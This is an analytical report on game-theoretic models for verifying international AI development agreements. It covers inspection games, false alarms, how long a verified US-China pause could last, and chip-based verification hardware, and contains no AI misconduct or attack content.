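Once a state is complying, every inspection looks like a waste, and the inspector is tempted to skip it. A state that expected this would start cheating again. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) describes Maschler's solution, in which the inspector uses a "roulette wheel" or similar device to choose when to inspect, with odds that the inspected state can verify. A treaty could require such draws and fund them in advance. The state must be able to check the odds but must not learn the result before the inspectors arrive.

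### When inspectors miss violations

If an inspection finds only a share λ of violations, both rates in the mixed equilibrium rise:

**inspection rate = gain ÷ [λ(gain + penalty)]**

**cheating rate = cost of an inspection ÷ (λ × loss averted)**

| Share of violations an inspection finds | Inspection rate | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 10% |
| 90% | 28% | 11% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% |
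| 30% | 83% | 33% |
| Below 25% | No rate deters | 100% |

Halving the share of violations that inspections find doubles the number of inspections needed to deter cheating. It also doubles cheating, because each inspection is worth less to the inspector. If inspections find less than 25% of violations, cheating is worthwhile even if the inspector comes every time. Heavier penalties help in this range, even without a commitment. With a penalty of 36, inspections could deter cheating as long as they found more than 10% of violations.

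Nuclear inspectors aim much higher than these minimums. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency's target is about a 90% chance of detecting significant diversions of nuclear material.

Repeated inspections can make up for poor ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who checks 8 of a company's 20 data-protection controls each year and spots 80% of the faults in those it checks. The auditor has a 32% chance of finding a particular fault in one year and a 69% chance over three. The three-year figure assumes that the auditor is equally likely to find the fault each year. But a data center that inspectors don't know about could escape every inspection.

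*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that a system of checks detects violations about as well as its worst component, because a rational cheat will try to evade that one. Suppose inspectors would catch 90% of violations at declared data centers but only 20% at hidden ones. A cheat would use a hidden one, and with a penalty of 12, no inspection rate would deter it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) therefore treats finding hidden computing capacity separately from monitoring known sites and tracking new chips.

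An agency that inspects several developers must also decide whether to divide its staff. Kolokoltsov and colleagues describe how Rudolf Avenhaus and Marc Kilgour answered this for two inspected parties. If half the staff would find more than half of what the full staff would, the agency should send half to each party. If half the staff would find less than half as much, the agency should send everyone to one party, chosen at random.

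### When inspectors accuse the innocent

Inspectors can also report violations that never took place. Suppose 10% of the parties they visit are cheating, inspections detect 80% of violations, and 5% of visits to honest parties produce a false alarm. Out of 1,000 inspections, the 100 visits to cheating parties would produce 80 genuine alarms and the 900 visits to honest parties would produce 45 false ones, so only 64% of alarms would be genuine.

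If only 1% of parties were cheating, the share of alarms that reflect real cheating would fall to about 14%. An alarm is therefore weaker evidence of cheating when an agreement is working well. False alarms also accumulate. A party that never cheats but is inspected every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

If every alarm triggers the penalty, honest parties are sometimes penalized too, which makes honesty less attractive. In this example, that raises the inspection rate needed to deter cheating only slightly, from 31% to 33%.

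An inspector who demands stronger evidence will raise fewer false alarms but miss more violations. Kolokoltsov and colleagues explain how Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir handle this trade-off. For a given rate of false alarms, they find the test that would miss the fewest violations if the cheat used the best way of hiding them from that test. They then choose the rate of false alarms by working out how each rate would affect both sides' behavior.

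The inspector could also check again before accusing anyone. If the second inspection has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, 97% of confirmed alarms are genuine. But the two inspections together catch only 64% of violations, so the inspector must carry out the first one 39% of the time to deter cheating. A second inspection would help much less if it relied on the same misleading evidence as the first.

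### Punishment when nobody has cheated

In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, Edward Green and Robert Porter (1984) explained why an agreement may depend on punishing rivals even when the evidence against them is probably wrong.

In one model, the members of a cartel agree to limit production but can see only the market price, not what the others produce. A low price may mean that a member has secretly sold more or that customers bought less. Whenever the price falls below an agreed level, the members fight a price war for a set time and then go back to cooperating.

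In equilibrium no cartel member cheats, so weak demand causes every price war. The members know this but still respond to low prices with a price war, because otherwise each of them could cheat and blame the market. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) makes the general point that when a player could gain in the current round by deviating, later play must depend on the public evidence, however noisy it is.

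In Gan's pause-or-advance game, suppose the two states have a discount factor of 0.9 and both see any alarm. An alarm sounds 5% of the time when both pause and 80% when one secretly advances. After an alarm, they race for one round and then pause again. A state that cheats gains 0.7 immediately but raises its chance of being punished by 75 percentage points, which lowers its expected future payoff by about 0.97. The loss exceeds the gain, so the agreement holds.

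With perfect evidence, the agreement would be worth 25 to each state, but false alarms reduce this to 24.4. If the states instead raced forever after the first alarm, the agreement would be worth 20.3 and would last 20 rounds on average, even though neither side ever cheated. Shorter punishments are better when evidence is unreliable, as long as they are severe enough to deter cheating.

These figures, which are the author's own, leave out the chance that a catastrophe ends the game. A price war costs a cartel some profit, but a round of AI racing could end in catastrophe. So an AI agreement would need a safer first response to an alarm, such as a follow-up inspection, before anyone returned to racing.

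### One inspection in two months

So far, the inspector could visit in any period. In Dresher's game, the inspector has only a limited number of visits, and the state knows how many are left. Von Stengel solves such games by working backwards from the last period.

In the simplest case, there are two months, one inspection and a state that wants to cheat once. As before, the gain is 4 and the penalty is 12. The inspection finds any violation committed in the same month, but a violation in the other month goes undetected.

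Suppose the state complies in the first month. If the inspector came that month, the state can cheat safely in the second month and gain 4. If the inspector didn't come, it will certainly come in the second month, so the state complies again and gets 0. If p is the chance of an inspection in the first month, waiting is worth 4p. Cheating in the first month is worth 4 − 16p, as before. The two are equal when p is 20%.

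Von Stengel's general answer for this case is

**p = 1 ÷ (2 + b)**

where b is the penalty divided by the gain. It is 3 here, and if the penalty only equaled the gain, p would be one-third. The inspector usually saves its visit for the second month because using it early leaves the state free to cheat.

Commitment matters here too. Suppose the inspector cares only about preventing undetected violations. If it can't commit, the state cheats in the first month half the time and gets away with a violation 50% of the time overall. If the inspector commits to the 20% chance, the state cheats only after the inspection has been used, and gets away with a violation 20% of the time.

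One inspection is far from enough over a longer period. The figures below apply von Stengel's formula to 12 months and an inspector that can commit.

| Inspections available in 12 months | Chance that they run out, leaving the state free to cheat |
|---|---|
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 30% |
| 4 | 15% |
| 6 | 2% |

A treaty could avoid this problem by fixing the odds of an inspection instead of the number. If inspectors made a random draw each month, with odds just above 25%, they would carry out about three inspections a year and the state would never have a safe month. With a quota of three, the state would have a safe month 30% of the time. The inspectors would need enough money for a year with many inspections, but they would have to carry out more than six only about once in 70 years. Von Stengel suggests a treaty based on frequency as an extension of his model.

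He also considers a state that breaks the rules several times, for example by stealing nuclear material in stages until it has enough for a bomb. The inspector usually doesn't know how many thefts have already succeeded, but it can use the same odds as long as the penalty for each theft is proportional to what that theft is worth.

### What changes for AI training runs

Each month of secretly training an AI model brings the developer closer to a working system, but a long run also gives inspectors many chances to notice it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for signs of training in a data center's electricity use, five minutes at a time. Some ways of hiding a run make detection in any one interval unlikely, but the paper finds that with enough observation the test catches even the runs that are hardest to detect. If a weekly check had a 10% chance of detecting a run,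 and each week's result were independent, 12 weeks of checks would have a 72% chance of detecting it. With a 1% rate of false alarms each week, an honest data center would have an 11% chance of at least one false alarm over the same period.

Von Stengel's condition on penalties is less likely to hold, because the last month of secret training might be worth far more than all the earlier months, and there may be no penalty large enough to match it. If a successful breakout were worth 50 instead of 4 and the penalty were still 12, inspections would have to find at least 81% of violations to deter cheating.

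Inspectors would also have to find violations in time. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) takes the goal of inspection from nuclear safeguards rules, which aim to deter violations "by the risk of early detection". An AI inspector has only the response window, the time in which the other side can respond to a breakout before it becomes decisive. If inspectors catch 80% of violations but half of those too late, their effective detection rate is 40%.

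Faster checks would make a sudden, decisive breakout harder. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that if checks ran almost in real time, a cheater might have to complete its decisive move within hours.

An agreement can also tolerate slower inspection when racing is more dangerous, because companies that fear the race itself have less reason to cheat. Fudenberg and Koh give a formula for the longest delay at which two companies would still keep pace with safety research. In their earlier example, pacing can last once the hazard rate reaches 0.5. Suppose that rate doesn't rise as the companies get further ahead of safety research. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.9 then makes the longest tolerable delay about seven times as long, and at 1.0 or above pacing can survive any delay.

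Penalties between states may be weak. In Gan's game, the loss from a round of renewed racing is about twice what a cheating state hoped to gain, compared with three times in the inspection example. The standard inspection game also assumes that the injured state will carry out the punishment.

Each of the two states is both an inspector and a possible cheat. If each cheated 10% of the time, independently of the other, at least one would be cheating 19% of the time. A state that wanted to leave the agreement could treat an ambiguous finding as proof of cheating, or invent a finding. A neutral agency would have less reason to do either. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists ambiguous findings among the problems that an agreement on AI still has to address.

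Gan's 2026 paper comes closest to modeling this situation as an inspection game, since both states spend resources monitoring each other and a breakout detected too late can't be reversed. But it assumes that monitoring never raises a false alarm, so it can't be used to estimate how often false alarms would push two honest states into a race.

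## How long could a verified pause between two states last?

Researchers who study inspection games usually take an agreement as given and ask how to police it. Gan also asks whether two states would agree to pay for the policing, and whether they would still think it worth paying for a year or two later. In his main example, they no longer do after about 19 months, even if neither has cheated and the gap between them hasn't changed.

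### Propose, accept, pause or cheat

The game covers one round of decisions, made on a date when both states review the pause.

1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, m. This is the average number of findings a month that the monitoring would produce if a state were cheating.
2. The laggard accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both states race.
3. If it accepts, each state pays 27m in advance.
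4. Each state then pauses or secretly advances, without seeing the other's choice.
5. If only one state advances, the monitoring may reveal it. If this happens within the response window, the other state can restart its own program or keep waiting. If it happens too late, the breakout succeeds.

Before the cost of monitoring, the payoffs are the same as in the pause-or-advance game: 2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for a successful breakout, 1.0 for a race and 0.6 for waiting while the rival advances. The threat to restart is believable because a state does better by racing than by waiting while its rival advances.

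Findings arrive at random, so the chance of at least one within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw).

### Two limits on monitoring

A state that cheats while its rival pauses gets 1.0 if the rival finds out in time and 3.2 if it doesn't. On average it gets

**1.0 + 2.2e^(−mw)**

Pausing brings 2.5, so monitoring deters cheating once 2.2e^(−mw) is no more than 1.5. In general, the requirement is

**m ≥ ln[(T − R) ÷ (C − R)] ÷ w**

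which is 0.383 ÷ w with these payoffs. At the start of the pause, the laggard would need 12 months to catch up with a halted leader, so the leader has 12 months to discover a breakout and respond. Monitoring must then produce at least 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average.

That gives only a 32% chance of detecting cheating within the 12 months. This is enough to deter it because, compared with pausing, a state that cheats gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails.

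The second limit comes from the cost. After paying for monitoring, each state values the pause at 2.5 − 27m. It could have 1.0 by refusing and racing, so it accepts only if

**m ≤ (C − R) ÷ cost per unit of monitoring**

which is 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.056. At the start, any level of monitoring between 0.032 and 0.056 satisfies both limits. Both states prefer the lowest, which leaves them with 1.64 each.

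At this level of monitoring, a breakout is not worth the risk, but a government that tried one anyway, perhaps because it misjudged the odds, would succeed 68% of the time. To reach the 90% detection rate that nuclear inspectors aim for, each state would have to spend about 5.2 on monitoring, more than three times what it gains from the pause. If each state spent the most it was willing to, monitoring would still catch only 49% of breakouts in time.

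### Why the response window shrinks

A pause stops both states from using their chips to build stronger AI, but Gan assumes that they keep installing more, doubling their computing power every six months. Quadrupling computing power only doubles the speed of research, so the laggard's potential research speed doubles every year. A laggard that breaks out in the second year starts with the same AI as one that breaks out on the first day, but improves it faster.

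| Months into the pause | Months the laggard needs to catch up | Findings a month needed to deter it | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At month 18.9, when the response window falls to 6.9 months, the cost of the monitoring needed to deter a breakout reaches the most that both states would accept to avoid a race. By month 24, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but it would cost so much that both states would rather race.

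A treaty with a fixed detection standard would therefore become inadequate without anyone breaking it. Inspectors who needed ten months to discover a breakout would be fast enough at the start, but if the laggard broke out at month 12, they would discover it more than a month after the laggard had caught up.

The date moves a great deal when the inputs change:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
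|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |

If monitoring costs half as much, the pause doesn't break down at month 31.8, because a state that started cheating after that month would run out of time before the restart scheduled for month 36. If monitoring costs twice as much, the states will pay for at most 0.028 findings a month, too few to deter a breakout even on the first day.

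A slow response also reduces how long the pause can last, by about four months for each month the leader spends checking a finding, making a decision and restarting its research.

### Making the pause itself safer

The states could also make the agreement last longer by making the pause more valuable. In Gan's simulation, the laggard normally builds up safety knowledge half as fast as the leader. If the agreement requires the laggard to match the leader's safety research, and inspectors check that it does, the risk of catastrophe over a 36-month pause falls from 2.3% to 1.6%.

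Cutting the game's 10% risk by the same proportion raises the value of mutual restraint from 2.5 to 2.6. Racing and breaking out become no safer, because a laggard that left the agreement would return to its old safety program. Each state is therefore less tempted to cheat and willing to pay more for monitoring. The pause can now survive with a response window of 5.4 months, and it lasts until month 25.5.

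Checking safety research would also add to the cost of monitoring, but the agreement still lasts longer than before as long as the increase is less than 27%.

### Rivals of similar strength

The laggard in the main example needs 12 months to cover a six-month lead because it relies mostly on the leader's ideas. A laggard with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, so the pause could never begin at the original price of monitoring, though it could at half that price.

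This matters because Gan's laggard does only as much research of its own as it would with 1.7% of the leader's computing power. Under Parrack's estimate that the United States has nine times as much computing power as China, the figure would be about 11%. If Chinese developers used their chips as efficiently as American ones and were still six months behind, the pause would stop holding between month 2.5 and month 8. (That comparison is the author's own.) For an agreement with China, this range is probably a better guide than 18.9, although nobody has measured how much Chinese progress depends on American ideas.

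When two states are equally capable, a secret advance immediately puts one of them ahead. If any lead were decisive, no amount of monitoring would deter such an advance. If a decisive lead required as much progress as the first 12 months of full-speed development, the pause could hold until month 12.4. If it required only six months' worth, the states could never agree to pause.

The pause also ends sooner if the leader would get more control than the laggard after a race. In the main example, the two states would split control equally. If the leader would instead get 55%, the laggard gains less from mutual restraint and more from a breakout, so the pause holds only until month 10.8. At 60%, it holds only until month 2.9. If the laggard would get 55%, the pause holds until month 25.7.

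### How far to trust the date

The result depends heavily on Gan's illustrative payoffs. Doubling the value of control from 4 to 8 would end the pause at about month 11, while cutting it to 3 would let the pause last until about month 30. These dates are the author's own calculations from the same formulas. The speed of AI development matters much less. Doubling the time between AI that automates engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists would move the end of the pause by less than a week.

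He also assumes that the laggard always has 12 months to respond if the leader breaks out of the pause. But the leader's computing power grows too. If 12 months of full-speed progress would give the leader a decisive advantage, the laggard's time to respond shrinks faster than the leader's, and the pause fails at month 12.4.

The game's risks of catastrophe, 10% for a pause and 40% for a race, are meant to represent what governments believe. In the scenario behind the simulation, though, a race carries an 80% risk. At that level, the leader can't believably threaten to restart for about the first six months, so an agreement is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. It isn't clear how the states would get to month 6.1, since they would have to pause for half a year before the threat that keeps them paused became believable.

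When the risk in a race is lower, at 28%, the threat to restart is believable from the first day, but the states gain so little from pausing that the agreement lasts about three days. At half the monitoring cost, it lasts 5.3 months. Both simulated levels of risk give much shorter agreements than the main example.

The game counts a breakout as successful once the laggard overtakes the paused leader, but overtaking doesn't win the race in the simulation. If the laggard cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months before restarting, the leader still finishes first, in month 39.6, because its research is almost eight times as fast as the laggard's. The breakout is worth 3.2 to the laggard only if the laggard can do something decisive with a temporary lead, such as disabling the leader's program. If only finishing first matters, the laggard has little reason to break out,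 and a breakout by the leader is the greater danger.

Mutual racing remains an equilibrium even after both states have accepted the monitoring and paid for it. At the lowest level of monitoring that deters cheating, a state that is certain its rival will pause does equally well by pausing or cheating, so any doubt makes cheating the better choice. More monitoring would let the pause survive some doubt. If the states paid for 0.045 findings a month at the start, each would pause as long as it thought its rival was at least 52% likely to do the same, and the pause would still be worth 1.29 to each, more than a race.

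Gan considers each review date separately and gives the pause the same value at each one. But two governments that met at month 12 and expected the agreement to collapse at month 19 might value it less, so it could fail sooner. He notes that repeated renewal might instead help, by giving both sides more future cooperation to protect. Discounting and the chance of a catastrophe during the pause weaken the agreement, because they reduce what a cheating state expects to lose from being caught late.

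The paper is new and has one author, an economist at Texas A&M University. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and says that he checked all of its output. Anyone can confirm the two limits on monitoring with a calculator, but the shrinking catch-up times depend on the simulation. The claim that a pause has a time limit is better supported than any estimate of that limit, because a later breakout will take less time as long as the laggard's computing power grows and its capability doesn't.

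### Could Plan A last five years?

The AI Futures Project, whose estimates Gan uses, has proposed a much longer pause. Its *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the plan's scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Without a deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 in this scenario.

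*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that the economy would still roughly double every year during the proposed slowdown, and that only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. Semafor notes that supporters of faster AI development have attacked the plan because they reject the idea that superintelligent AI will inevitably destroy humanity. A government that agreed with these critics would see less to gain from a pause and spend less on monitoring it.

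If computing power kept doubling every six months, as Gan assumes, it would grow about a thousandfold during a five-year pause. In an extension of his simulation, a laggard using all its chips near the end of the pause could catch up in little more than a month. Monitoring would have to cost less than a fifth of what Gan assumes.

Plan A tries to stop a country that cheats from using all its chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that auditors would check the data centers, known as "whitesites", and the factories that make new chips. Each country could then be confident that it could monitor the use of at least 98.5% of the other's chips.

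A secret project would have only the remaining 1.5% of computing power. It could work at about 12% of the laggard's normal speed, assuming that quadrupling computing power doubles research speed. This greatly changes the result of the author's calculation. The laggard would need more than seven months to catch up until late in the pause, and by then the scheduled restart would come before it could finish. With Gan's payoffs and monitoring costs, the agreement could hold for all five years.

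This is encouraging for Plan A, but it depends on the auditors finding nearly every chip. *Additional research for Plan A* says that the team had differing intuitions about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain about them. The plan also pauses at a much higher level of AI capability than the game does, and a small number of hidden chips might achieve more with AI that capable.

A state could also cheat in the open. If it expelled the auditors near the end of the five years, it would have all its chips back, and its rival would have only weeks to restart. Better detection wouldn't help, because the rival would know at once. The rival would need a research program it could restart almost immediately.

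The extra computing power would be dangerous even if nobody cheated. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* calls it "dry tinder" that could make development faster and more dangerous after a badly managed pause, possibly leaving the world worse off than before. An agreement that stopped both countries from adding chips would deal with both problems, and in Gan's model the response window would stop shrinking. The agreement would also require the states to give up far more than research, since the same chips serve ordinary customers.

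### Where the United States and China stood by December 2026

Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Plan A's call for the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown". After Trump and Xi met in Washington that September, the two governments instead promised to talk, setting up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreeing to create a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which differ mainly in what they call the dialogue. Washington calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred term for AI, while Beijing calls it the AI Dialogue.

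Both statements promised another exchange by the end of November. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Scott Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue when the presidents met in Shenzhen that month. He wanted them to share good practices for testing advanced models and to set up a direct line for warnings about serious incidents. Two days before the meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements didn't specify who would staff the line or what would happen after a warning.

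A direct line could speed up the response to a breakout, but it would do little to reveal one, because a state secretly training a model would not report itself. Sharing tests might make both countries' AI safer. It would extend a pause, as matched safety research does, only if the countries had agreed to pause and could check each other's safety work.

The day after the presidents met on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed that AI should never take major military action without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. The Chinese foreign ministry said that AI should remain under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower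 agreement that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Even a detailed version of the Shenzhen agreement would restrict only how armies use AI, so both countries could still develop it as fast as they like. It would also need verification, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

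Trump sent mixed signals about going further. He said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). At the same summit, he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent insisted that the United States must stay ahead.

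Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In Gan's model, such limits would help a pause last by slowing a Chinese breakout.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. Their trade truce runs only until 10 January, according to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

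## Can AI development be checked without exposing its secrets?

Gan's model includes a cost for monitoring but doesn't specify what the monitors would look at. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check each other's compliance with several kinds of AI agreement. Harack and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics, so that their conclusions don't depend on good luck. Their institute, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes an ideal check as one that shows a party is following the rules while both sides keep their most important secrets.

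### What an inspector could see

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* distinguishes between checks that need little or no access to the suspected country, checks that the country has to allow, and checks that depend on rules about hardware. Between them, these could give an inspector five main kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
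| Chip counts | How much computing power a party has | What the chips are doing, and whether there are others |
| Data-center power | How hard a site is working | Which model it is training or running, and for what purpose |
| Training records | How a developer built a model | Whether the records are complete |
| Declared workloads | What each group of chips is supposed to be doing | Whether the declaration is true |
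| Staff testimony | Plans and work that nobody wrote down | Whether staff know enough, and feel free to talk |

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to count because they are physical objects made in a few factories. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Onni Aarne and James Petrie, proposes a register of chip factories, AI chips and data centers, with intelligence agencies searching for anything missing from it. Aarne and Petrie accept that small amounts of computing power would go undetected, but doubt that this would matter for the most powerful models. It could matter more over time, because better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips, so any limit based on computing power would need regular revision.

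An inspector who knows how many chips a site has and how much electricity it uses still can't tell whether its owner is following safety rules. *International Agreements on AI Safety* therefore proposes combining a limit on computing power with audits of models, information security and company governance. Those audits would take inspectors much closer to a developer's secrets.

### Why arms control is rare

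In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom limit their weapons because the inspections that would prove compliance could also help an enemy. They argue that fear of secret cheating alone doesn't explain why agreements are rare, because a state could always dispel that fear by letting inspectors in.

In their model, one state might build a new weapon, and the other might respond with war or a buildup of its own. For a deal to work, the chance that inspections catch a secret program must be high enough to deter the first state from starting one. The inspections must also not reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better to exploit what it learns than to keep the deal.

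The first requirement is

**δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k**

where δ is the discount factor, τ the chance of detecting a secret program in a given period, λ the chance that the program succeeds in that period, and k its cost. G is how much better off the state would be with the weapon than if it were punished for cheating. S is what the two states save by avoiding conflict, which is also the most that the inspecting state can offer as a reward for compliance.

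To see how the requirements interact, suppose two states share a benefit of 1 each month and have a discount factor of 0.99, making the benefit worth 100 in total. A conflict now would leave the inspecting state with 60 and the other state with 30, and destroy 10. With the new weapon, the other state would get 80 from a conflict. A secret program to build it costs 0.1 a month and has a 2% chance of success each month. Inspectors then need a 7% chance of detecting the program each month. If its monthly chance of success were 4%, they would need a 16% chance.

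These numbers and those in the table below are the author's own. The table adds the second requirement through the assumption that each percentage point of detection also shifts some of the value of a conflict from the inspected state to the inspecting state.

| Value shifted by each percentage point of detection | Monthly detection needed to deter cheating | Most detection the inspected state can safely allow | Is a deal possible? |
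|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | No limit | Yes |
| 0.5 | 8% | 18% | Yes |
| 2 | 12% | 5% | No |

Coe and Vaynman find that when inspections reveal nothing useful to an attacker, a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat and however slowly the other side would respond. Inspectors can make up for either problem by looking harder. Gan's pause eventually fails because looking harder costs money, but Coe and Vaynman leave out inspection costs, which they consider tiny compared with the cost of weapons and war. They also assume that inspectors never raise a false alarm.

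Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three sets of negotiations. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections even though it had suspended its programs by 1996. They conclude that Iraq feared the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the outside world, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

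Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have shown how weak its forces were, while France insisted on them because it couldn't otherwise be sure that Germany remained weaker. The great powers had more success limiting battleships, as they did at Washington in 1922, because spies could count them without anyone's permission. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself. The 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles did include inspections, but only after both sides had come to see such inspections as fairly safe.

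Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but the figure doesn't show that fear of inspections caused all of that spending. A government that wants to keep its weapons can also cite the risk of spying as an excuse to refuse inspections, and historians may not be able to tell from the diplomatic record whether the fear was real.

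### Is AI easier to inspect than missiles?

According to Coe and Vaynman, the danger of inspections depends on how closely inspectors have to look and what other secrets they might find. They compare a ban on making the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on assembling it into weapons. The first is easier to check because making the material is slow and happens at a few large reactors and enrichment plants, whereas assembly is quick and could take place at many military bases.

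The hardware for training the most advanced AI resembles nuclear reactors and enrichment plants, while research on algorithms and changes to a finished model are more like assembling a bomb.

AI inspections risk giving away more than missile inspections do. Counting missiles doesn't give an inspector a missile, but anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, gets the capability itself. An inspector can also remember an algorithm without copying anything. The leader has the most to lose from such leaks. A laggard might worry more that inspectors would reveal the location of its data centers to a rival that wanted to sabotage them.

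Coe and Vaynman also expect inspections to be less risky for a country with a free press, where civilian companies own the sites, than for a secretive one whose military controls them. That would make inspections easier for the United States to accept than for China, except that American AI companies have valuable secrets of their own.

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a 2026 post, expresses confidence that the two countries could check each other's compliance, citing the success of nuclear verification. Coe and Vaynman attribute much of that success to limits on things each side could count from a distance. Limits on chips or large data centers would follow that example, unlike limits on how companies do their research.

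### Chips that report or enforce the rules

Special hardware might let inspectors check that AI chips have followed agreed rules without seeing what the chips computed. Aarne and Petrie describe "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", in which each AI chip comes with a second processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The second processor could confirm that the chip had followed the rules, and could also block any computation that broke them.

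Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to compare agreements that only verify with agreements in which the chips enforce the rules. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each of two states, and both losing the race and a catastrophe are worth 0. Neither state gains by cheating as long as

**U × (1 − p) × w < 1**

where U is the value of winning the race, p is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and w is the cheating state's chance of winning. If U is 1.5 and p is 10%, cheating pays only when w is above 74%. If U is 2, it pays once w is above 56%.

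(They also say that cheating never pays if p is above 1 ÷ U. Their own condition gives 1 − 1 ÷ U instead. With U at 1.5, the threshold is a 33% risk of catastrophe, not 67%.)

When chips are used only for verification, a cheating state gains relatively little because its rival soon finds out and can start racing almost as quickly. If the cheater's chance of winning were 55%, cheating would be worth 0.74 in the example above, so the agreement would hold. But either state could cheat at any time, and both would still have huge numbers of unrestricted chips, so if the agreement collapsed, the race could be sudden and very dangerous. That danger might discourage cheating. If it raised p to 30%, cheating would be worthwhile only for a state at least 95% sure of winning.

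When chips enforce the rules, a state can cheat only by finding a way around the chips' limits. A state that succeeds gains much more, because its rival's chips still obey those limits. With an 85% chance of winning, cheating would be worth 1.15, and the agreement would fail. The 55% and 85% are illustrative.

An agreement that relies only on verification is therefore more stable when detection is fast and both states are ready to restart. An agreement enforced through hardware is more stable when neither state expects to find a reliable way around it. A state that had to open up its chips one at a time would gain an advantage slowly, but a software flaw might free many from the restrictions at once.

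Enforcement also gives power to whoever approves the rules. Aarne and Petrie suggest that permission to use each set of rules could expire, so that every chip would need regular updates. If the states couldn't agree on an update, all the chips might stop working. A state that had secretly freed its own chips from the rules could disable everyone else's by refusing to approve an update. Letting a majority extend the old rules would reduce this danger, but with only three approvers, two could still act together against the third.

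A leading state that is confident of winning might not join either kind of agreement. Aarne and Petrie think a state with an 80% chance of winning might still sign, but with their main inputs its expected payoff is 1.08 from racing and 1 from signing. It would join if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%, rather than the 10% in their main inputs, or if the trailing state offered concessions.

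### How ready is the hardware?

The system does not yet exist in a form that rival states could trust. Some parts exist, including commercial security chips and open-source designs, but Aarne and Petrie warn that commercial products may not be secure enough and that existing protection against tampering may be too weak. Rival states would also worry about hidden flaws. They could design the system together, or each could supply a security processor for the same chip, and the chip would shut down if the two processors gave different results.

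Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose detailed tests on about one finished device in every 1,000. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one, rising to 90% for about 2,300 devices. This sampling is useful against a state that needs thousands of chips for a secret training run. But someone who only wanted to steal a finished model might need to compromise just one device, which the sample would almost certainly miss.

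Older chips would remain outside the system. Gan's model assumes that computing power in its two states doubles every six months. If the world's computing power grew at that rate and every new chip had the hardware, older chips would make up half of the total after six months and 6% after two years. Their share would take about three years to fall to the 1.5% that Plan A expects its auditors to miss. Guaranteed hardware could therefore help maintain a long agreement, but an agreement that began soon would have to rely on people for its first few years.

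### Evaluators inside the companies

AI companies face a similar trade-off when they let in outsiders. Amodei promised in September 2026 that outside evaluators would have access like an employee's, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI.

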